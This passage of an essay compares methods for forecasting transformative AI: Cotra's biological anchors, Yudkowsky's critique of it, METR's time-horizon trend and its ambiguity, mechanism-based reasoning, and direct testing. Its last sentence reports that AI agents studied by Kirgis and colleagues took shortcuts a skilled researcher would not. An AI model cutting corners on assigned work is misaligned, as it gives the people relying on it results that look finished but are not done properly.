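Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, uses human beings as a measure in a different way. She wanted to know when developers could afford to train an AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she looked for comparable quantities in biology. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to grow up and learn a profession, the total is

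$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most of the weight to estimates in between. These assumed a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and used machine learning results to estimate how much training it would need. She combined these with forecasts of prices, spending and improvements in algorithms, and got a median date of around 2050.

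In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky called forecasting AI from the brain's computation a trick that never works. He argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses. Similarly, an engineer in 1900 could not have worked out how much fuel an aeroplane needed from how much food a pigeon eats. Moravec had compared brains and computers in a similar way in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010.

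Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the framework was better for setting bounds than for picking a year. That is a fair defence, but the bounds are wide. The two extremes are 17 powers of ten apart, so developers would reach them 51 years apart if effective compute grew tenfold every three years, and 17 years apart if it grew tenfold every year. The date therefore depends at least as much on the growth rate as on facts about brains.

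Developers have since trained language models with far more than 10²⁴ operations, and the first ones to exceed that figure did not transform the economy. This counts against the lowest estimate, but Cotra had given that estimate a weight of only 5%. In 2022 she moved her own median forecast earlier, to about 2040.

Cotra's method avoids the mistake Yudkowsky's chapter describes, because it doesn't assume that a machine will think or feel like a person. It does assume that the amount of computation a brain needs is a rough guide to how much a machine needs. In 2020 she had little other evidence for her question, and a very uncertain estimate can still help someone who would otherwise assume that transformative AI was either imminent or centuries away.

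### Trends, mechanisms and tests

Forecasters who extend a measured trend don't have to imagine what a machine is like. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Reaching a month of work (167 hours) would take about five more doublings, or three years at that pace. At one doubling every 4.3 months, a more recent estimate, it would take less than two years.

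But the same trend can support very different forecasts. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable curves to METR's data and found that they matched the past equally well but diverged sharply afterward. METR gives another example, a forecasting model in which changing a single uncertain parameter can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. A trend in software tasks is also weak evidence about physical tasks such as making coffee.

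Reasoning from how a system works can show when a trend will break. Yudkowsky points out that engineers can promise a bridge will carry 30 tonnes because they chose a design they understand. But no one designed the inside of a language model that way, and researchers can explain only part of what happens there. A wrong account of how a system works can also make a forecaster too confident. Kasparov, for example, relied on a mistaken theory of how chess computers worked and what they could never do.

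Testing a system on the job itself requires the fewest assumptions, but it is slow and expensive. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each took days of an expert's time. The results describe the systems tested, so a forecaster still needs a trend or a mechanism to judge what the next ones will do.

All three methods use some human comparison. METR measures tasks in hours of human work, and Kirgis and colleagues held the agents to the standard of a human conference. Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that language models should be measured against people, because human thinking is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learned from human writing. They agree that researchers presumably have to start from human abilities, but say researchers should use them only as a guide to what to look for, and revise that guide as they learn how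 the models work.

Comparisons with people can also produce good forecasts when they are specific enough to check. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve people, and ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not.
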